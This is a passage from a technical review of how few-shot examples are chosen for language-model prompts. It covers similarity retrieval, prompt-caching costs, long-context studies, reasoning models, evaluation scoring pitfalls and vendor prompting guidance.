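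General-purpose embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. Choosing examples by similarity should therefore work best when the subject largely decides the answer, as in sorting news by topic, and worst when the answer depends on something subtler. That would explain why it fails on speech from patients. For any particular task, a small test comparing similar examples with random ones is a better guide than this rule of thumb.

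### What the pool contains

Retrieval can only return examples that are in the pool. In most of these studies, the pool and the test questions come from the same benchmark, so the pool is likely to contain questions similar to each query. Real pools are often less well matched to the queries. Chang and Fosler-Lussier found that solved SQL questions about a different database helped far less than questions about the same one, and Bodner's gains from retrieval largely disappeared when the pool came from an earlier year.

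Selected examples can help even when they match the query poorly. On 417 harder AppWorld tasks involving apps that no record in the pool used, GPT-4o solved 38.7% with two records chosen by Set-BSR and 33.6% with the hand-written one. The model probably picked up general habits from the records, such as looking up an app's documentation before using it. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) ran a similar test on the detection of illegal advertising, leaving one category, such as gambling or weapons, out of the examples and measuring performance on it. For more than half of the 12 categories, performance fell by less than 6%. Advertisements for different illegal goods evidently have enough in common for a model to decide whether an advertisement is illegal. Naming the category would presumably depend more on having an example of it.

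Retrieval also works less well with a small pool of examples, because even the closest one may be unlike the query. Methods that measure how much each example helps have an advantage here, because they don't need an example to resemble the query.

### The cost of a new prompt for every query

Choosing examples separately for each query adds computation that accuracy tables don't show. Because the causal mask keeps later text from affecting earlier text, a model can process a fixed set of examples once, store the result, and reuse it for every query. If the examples differ from query to query, the model must reprocess the prompt from the first example that changes.

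Suppose eight examples take up 2,000 tokens and each query 100. If the examples are fixed, the model can process them once and reuse the stored result, so 1,000 queries require 2,000 + 1,000 × 100 = 102,000 new tokens. If examples are retrieved for each query, the model must process 1,000 × 2,100 = 2.1 million, about twenty times as many. The real difference is smaller because reading the stored result also takes time and memory, but for a busy service it could outweigh an accuracy gain of one or two points. A set chosen once, for instance by influence, avoids this extra processing.

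Agents are less affected by this problem because the records chosen for a task stay the same through all its steps, and the computation on them can be reused. Snippets placed at the end of the prompt leave the text before them unchanged, which allows the computation on that text to be reused too. The token counts from Gupta and colleagues add up all the input at every step, so they probably overstate the extra computation for a system that stores and reuses earlier results.

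Putting a few fixed examples first and one or two retrieved ones after them, next to the query, partly avoids reprocessing examples for each query. Another option is to use the methods described earlier that process each example independently. A model could then process every example in the pool once and combine the stored results for any query, but it could not compare the examples with one another.

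## Does choosing examples still pay with long prompts and reasoning models?

The selection methods in the previous section mostly fill a prompt with eight examples or fewer. The case for these methods is weaker with newer models. Their prompts can hold hundreds or thousands of examples, so the useful ones are probably included even without selection, and models that reason before they answer may not need examples at all.

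### Why a long prompt could make selection unnecessary

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 solved examples in a pool would help with a particular query. A random set of 8 has a 15% chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to 74% with 64 random examples and 99% with 200. If the model can find the helpful example among the others, choosing examples by retrieval adds little.

A fixed set of examples also avoids the reprocessing that retrieval requires, and the saving grows with prompt length. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) points out that with retrieval, the number of token comparisons per query grows with the square of the length of the examples. With a stored set, it grows only in proportion to that length. For 20,000 tokens of examples and a 100-token query, retrieval takes about 200 million comparisons and a stored set takes about 2 million.

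### What the 2024 studies found

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested models with about 7 billion parameters on five classification tasks with 6 to 151 labels. They compared using one random set of examples for every query with using BM25 to retrieve examples for each query. More examples helped a lot. For a version of Llama 2 that accepts 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 random examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points.

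The table shows how many points retrieval gained over random examples in three versions of Llama 2, each with the largest number of examples tested.

| Task (number of labels) | 4,000-token version | 32,000-token version | 80,000-token version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (6) | 5.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| TREC-fine (50) | 17.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| NLU (68) | 11.5 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Banking-77 (77) | 36.0 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
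| Clinic-150 (151) | 26.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

The average gap falls from 19 points to 6 and then to 4. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that using a single random set lowers accuracy by at most 5 points at the longest lengths, but this is true only of the 80,000-token version. Mistral-7B, for instance, still lost 9.1 points on TREC-fine with the most examples it was given. A short prompt with retrieved examples could also beat a long one with random examples. On Banking-77, a set of customer questions to a bank, the 4,000-token version got 92.4% this way and the 80,000-token version got 88.0%.

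To find out why long prompts help, the researchers restricted attention so that each example could draw only on nearby examples, while the query could still draw on all of them. Accuracy hardly changed, so the main benefit seems to come from giving the query more examples to draw on rather than from comparing distant examples with one another. Comparing nearby examples does seem to matter, since accuracy on Clinic-150 fell by 25.7 points when the researchers sorted 1,169 examples by label.

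Stronger models needed fewer examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved on Clinic-150 at first but levelled off early, and part of their gain came from learning which labels existed.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* tests Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. With 64 examples in the prompt, it compares random choice with four rules: choosing examples similar to the query, choosing varied examples, arranging examples from easy to hard, and using only hard examples. The table shows how many times each rule beat random choice by a statistically significant margin.

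| Rule | Translation (18 tests) | Summarisation (9) | Reasoning (12) | Classification (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the query | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Varied | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Easy to hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hard only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Outside classification, the rules won 5 of 156 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In classification they won 13 of 60, and varied examples won 6 of 15. So the paper's main claim, that selection brings no significant gain in almost all cases, fits the other three kinds of task better than it fits classification.

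The paper's explanation is coverage, measured as the volume that a set of examples encloses when each example is represented as a point in space. In almost every dataset, 64 examples enclosed over 80% of the volume of the full pool. But a set can enclose a query without containing any example close to it, which may be why selection still helped on tasks with many labels.

### A few strong examples against the full set

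Earlier in this report, three well-chosen solutions beat the full set of the model's correct answers. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, studied this more closely on reasoning tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The examples were solutions that the model had written itself and got right. The researchers ranked them as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the examples, and measure the model's accuracy with each subset in the prompt.
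2. Fit a statistical model that predicts accuracy from which examples are present.
3. Use it to estimate how much each example raises accuracy, averaged over the subsets.
4. Build prompts from the top of the ranking or from the bottom, and test them on separate questions.

On a shape-recognition task, the ten best examples did at least as well as the thirty worst. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, accuracy with fewer than 20 of the best examples came close to accuracy with all 42. On the other two tasks, accuracy peaked early and then fell as the researchers added weaker examples. On the shapes task, accuracy had kept rising as they added randomly drawn examples, so someone looking only at that trend would have concluded that more examples are always better.

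Long prompts were still useful. Wan and colleagues put the five best examples in the prompt and had the model solve the training questions again. The new solutions made better examples than the original ones at every prompt length tested. Their method, BRIDGE, alternates between finding the best subset of examples and using it to rewrite the solutions.

*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* takes a different route to a single fixed set. It treats choosing examples like choosing training data:

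1. Take a small model, and put a short run of adjustable numbers where the examples would normally go.
2. Train those numbers on the whole pool, leaving the model itself unchanged.
3. For each example, record the gradient, the direction in which that example would push the numbers, at the start and after every pass through the pool.
4. Build up a set whose average push is as close as possible to that of the whole pool. Then try swapping examples in and out, up to 32 times.

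In an invented case, suppose each push is described by two numbers. The pool's average push is (1, 1), and three examples have pushes A = (1.2, 0.2), B = (0.8, 1.8) and C = (1.1, 0.5). The method picks C first because it is closest to the average. It then adds B, because B and C together average (0.95, 1.15). Adding A instead would give (1.15, 0.35), which is further from the pool's average, because A pushes in nearly the same direction as C.

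Across nine datasets and prompts with 4 to 128 examples, the chosen sets beat random ones by about 4% on Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and by about 2% on five other models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. A small model chose the examples in every case, so the search takes little computation.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they tested different ways of choosing examples. *Revisiting* chose them by properties expected to help, such as similarity or difficulty. Wan and colleagues chose them by measured accuracy, which is much closer to what they wanted to improve. A search based on accuracy can succeed on a task where a rule based on similarity fails.

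The example pools also differed. Wan and colleagues had at most about 200 examples per task, all of which would fit in the prompt. Model-written solutions vary in quality even when their answers are right, so leaving out the poor ones can help. Bertsch and colleagues had thousands of short labelled questions, so each one was a small part of the prompt.

Gains of 2% to 4% are easy to miss. On the reasoning datasets in *Revisiting*, random examples scored 0.650 with a spread of 0.020, so a 2% gain would be only 0.013, which is less than the spread. Most likely, selection still helps with long prompts, but by a few points instead of the twenty or more it once gave. Whether that justifies the work depends on how many queries will reuse the selected examples.

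Searching for examples by accuracy also becomes harder as prompts grow. According to *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models* (2026), one example's effect often depends on the others shown with it, so a search has to run the model on many whole prompts. The paper proposes comparing candidate sets with state space models, a different kind of network that handles long text with less computation.

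### Worked solutions and strong models

On math problems, strong models may gain nothing from examples, no matter how well they are chosen. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* on GSM8K and MATH, using open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

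Cheng and colleagues first found a fault in the usual scoring of GSM8K. Common evaluation programs take the last number in the output as the answer, so they misjudge many outputs that give the answer in a box and then add more text. Examples led the models to use a format that the programs could read, which made the examples seem to improve reasoning. After they corrected the scoring, prompts without examples scored higher than any prompt with examples had under the old rule.

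They then retrieved eight worked solutions per query with seven methods, ranging from random choice to more elaborate ones, and used the corrected scoring throughout. With most models, on both benchmarks, prompts with examples did no better than prompts without them, or did worse. Changing the number of examples improved results by about 0.2% at most. Solutions written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better than ordinary ones, but beat the prompt without examples in only a few settings.

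Replacing half the words in the example solutions with "XXX" usually reduced accuracy only slightly, particularly for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly ignore the examples and follow the instruction. But the models may read the solutions and need nothing in them, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

Weaker models still learned from the solutions. Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B improved significantly, even with the corrected scoring, which removed any benefit from layout. This fits the earlier finding that PaLM 2, a model from 2023, gained a lot by copying the method in its examples. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same split between weaker and stronger models on a different skill, reasoning from generalisations that have exceptions, such as "birds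 fly". Examples raised the scores of Llama 2 Chat 7B by 29% and Claude 3 Haiku by 25%, but barely changed those of the best models, apart from Claude 3 Opus, which lost 7%.

### Models that reason before answering

Chung and colleagues, whose method of ordering worked solutions appears earlier, also tested prompts with up to 128 worked solutions to maths problems. As they added solutions, the results of ordinary models such as Llama 3.3 70B were unstable and often fell, while the reasoning models QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models improved fairly steadily.

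To check that the reasoning was responsible, the researchers gave the Qwen3 models the same 128 examples with reasoning switched on and off. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Geometry | Number theory | Detective novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 73.1 | 91.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 65.8 | 88.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 67.0 | 84.6 | 69.5 |
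| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 62.6 | 79.8 | 66.9 |

Reasoning would probably help on these problems even without examples, so the table alone does not show that reasoning helps a model use them. Better evidence comes from Qwen3-14B, whose geometry score rose from 66.2% to 73.1% when the number of examples increased from 16 to 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. The solutions seem to have replaced some of the work the model would otherwise have done.

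*From Harm to Help* (2025) found the opposite. Adding worked solutions to the prompt lowered accuracy for Qwen3 models and for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One of the distilled models, with 32 billion parameters, got worse as the number of examples rose. The distilled models had trained on solutions in the same style as the examples, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain their drop in accuracy.

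Both results can be true, because a rise between 16 and 128 examples does not show that 128 are better than none. Accuracy could drop with the first few examples and then recover. The example solutions also differed, since Chung and colleagues used the ones supplied with the datasets, while *From Harm to Help* used DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, which gives a model much more to copy. A direct test would give the same models 0, 16 and 128 examples with each kind of solution.

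For each query, Chung and colleagues retrieved the solved problems with the most similar questions. On geometry, number theory and detective novels, these examples did worse than the least similar ones or the original set. Two problems may have similar wording but need different methods. On Banking-77, where similar questions usually have the same label, the most similar examples did best.

### When a few examples make things worse

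Even on an easy classification task, the best number of examples can be zero. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) gave five models between 0 and 8 examples on the news-sorting task AG News and measured their macro-F1 on 200 articles.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
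| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The changes for the first two models are too small to be significant. Llama 3.1 8B needed one example, probably to learn how to answer, and Llama 3.3 70B did best with none. Scoring mattered here too, but in the other direction, because an early version of the program that read the answers missed labels inside longer sentences and made Llama 3.3 70B look far worse with examples than it was.

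The remaining losses may be due more to these particular examples than to the use of examples in general. Dwivedi and Soni tested only one set for each number of examples and always grouped it by topic, so the last example came from the same topic every time. With three examples or fewer, at least one topic was missing. Majority-label bias, recency bias and missing labels could each have lowered the scores, and testing several random sets in random orders would have shown how much.

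An apparent loss in accuracy from adding examples can also come from missing answers. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of reasoning about dates and clock times, reports that GPT-5-nano fell from 76.6% with two examples to 65.8% with eight. But the tests run through a commercial service returned answers to only 478 of the 500 questions with two examples and 412 with eight, and the scoring counted missing answers as wrong. If GPT-5-nano was the model affected, it got about 80% of the answered questions right both times. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, rose from 12.0% with no examples to 41.4% with eight.

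### What developers advise

None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026 with reasoning turned on. For those models, the developers' documentation is the best available guide, although it doesn't include the measurements behind its advice.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, recommends examples mainly to control format, tone and structure. It advises making them relevant and varied, and marking them off from the instructions. It also recommends worked examples for models that reason, which it says shape how the model approaches similar problems. But it recommends general instructions over a detailed plan for the reasoning, because the model's own approach is often better than one a person would prescribe.

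Google's *Prompt design strategies* favours examples most strongly. It recommends always including some and says that clear examples can make the instructions unnecessary. But Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says that clear instructions should always accompany examples. The evidence from deleting task definitions supports Google Cloud's advice, since two examples could not convey the full list of labels or the boundaries between them.

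OpenAI's advice has been more cautious. For its early reasoning models, it suggested trying a prompt without examples first and adding some only if the output needed them, and it warned that examples must match the instructions closely. This surprised Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, because adding examples was the most powerful prompting tip he knew. An OpenAI help page recommends a similar sequence for models in general, starting with no examples, then adding a few, then fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* still has a section on examples and recommends a diverse range of inputs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* consists of instructions to paste into a prompt, on topics such as writing style and finishing long tasks, and does not discuss solved examples.

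Both OpenAI and Anthropic also offer a feature that forces the output to fit a given structure. Anthropic suggests using it for classification, with the valid labels listed in the structure. The feature guarantees the format and the set of allowed answers, which examples used to show.

### Tasks that still gain from examples

Examples should still help a strong model when they contain something it cannot know or work out from the instruction, such as a private format. Cheng and colleagues found that even strong models needed examples to produce the layout that the scoring program expected. Forcing the output into a set structure can fix the field names but not a house style, such as how a shop abbreviates its products, which a few examples would show.

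Examples also matter when the labels are unfamiliar. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses classification tasks with up to 151 categories in which numbers replace the category names. The model can learn what each number means only from the examples, whereas in most of the study's other tasks the examples show only the format. A list of the categories with their numbers would give the model the same information in far fewer tokens, so the examples are essential only if nobody has such a list or the categories are hard to describe.

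A task whose rules exist only in the prompt can also need examples. In the fruit-grid puzzle described earlier, Matsutani and colleagues found that examples helped even strong models such as GPT-6.1 Terra. With full reasoning, though, those models might have needed fewer examples or only a written explanation.

Specialised classification is probably the most common case in practice. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) asked two AI tools to sort school maths exercises by how much thinking they require, using a published guide for teachers. Adding two example exercises for each of the four categories raised Gemini 3 Flash from 7 correct out of 12 to 8, and Coteach, a tool for teachers, from 6 to 9. Gemini's gain of one exercise could easily be chance, because between two versions of Gemini tested without examples, three answers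 became right and three became wrong, leaving the total at 7. The researchers also reformatted the guide when they added the examples, which may have helped.

Bodner's tests on decision models, described earlier, are firmer evidence that correctly labelled examples help. This method suits a company's own categories well, because the company decides what they mean. The shop decided what counts as FAULT or BILLING, for example, and its past decisions are often the only complete record of those definitions.
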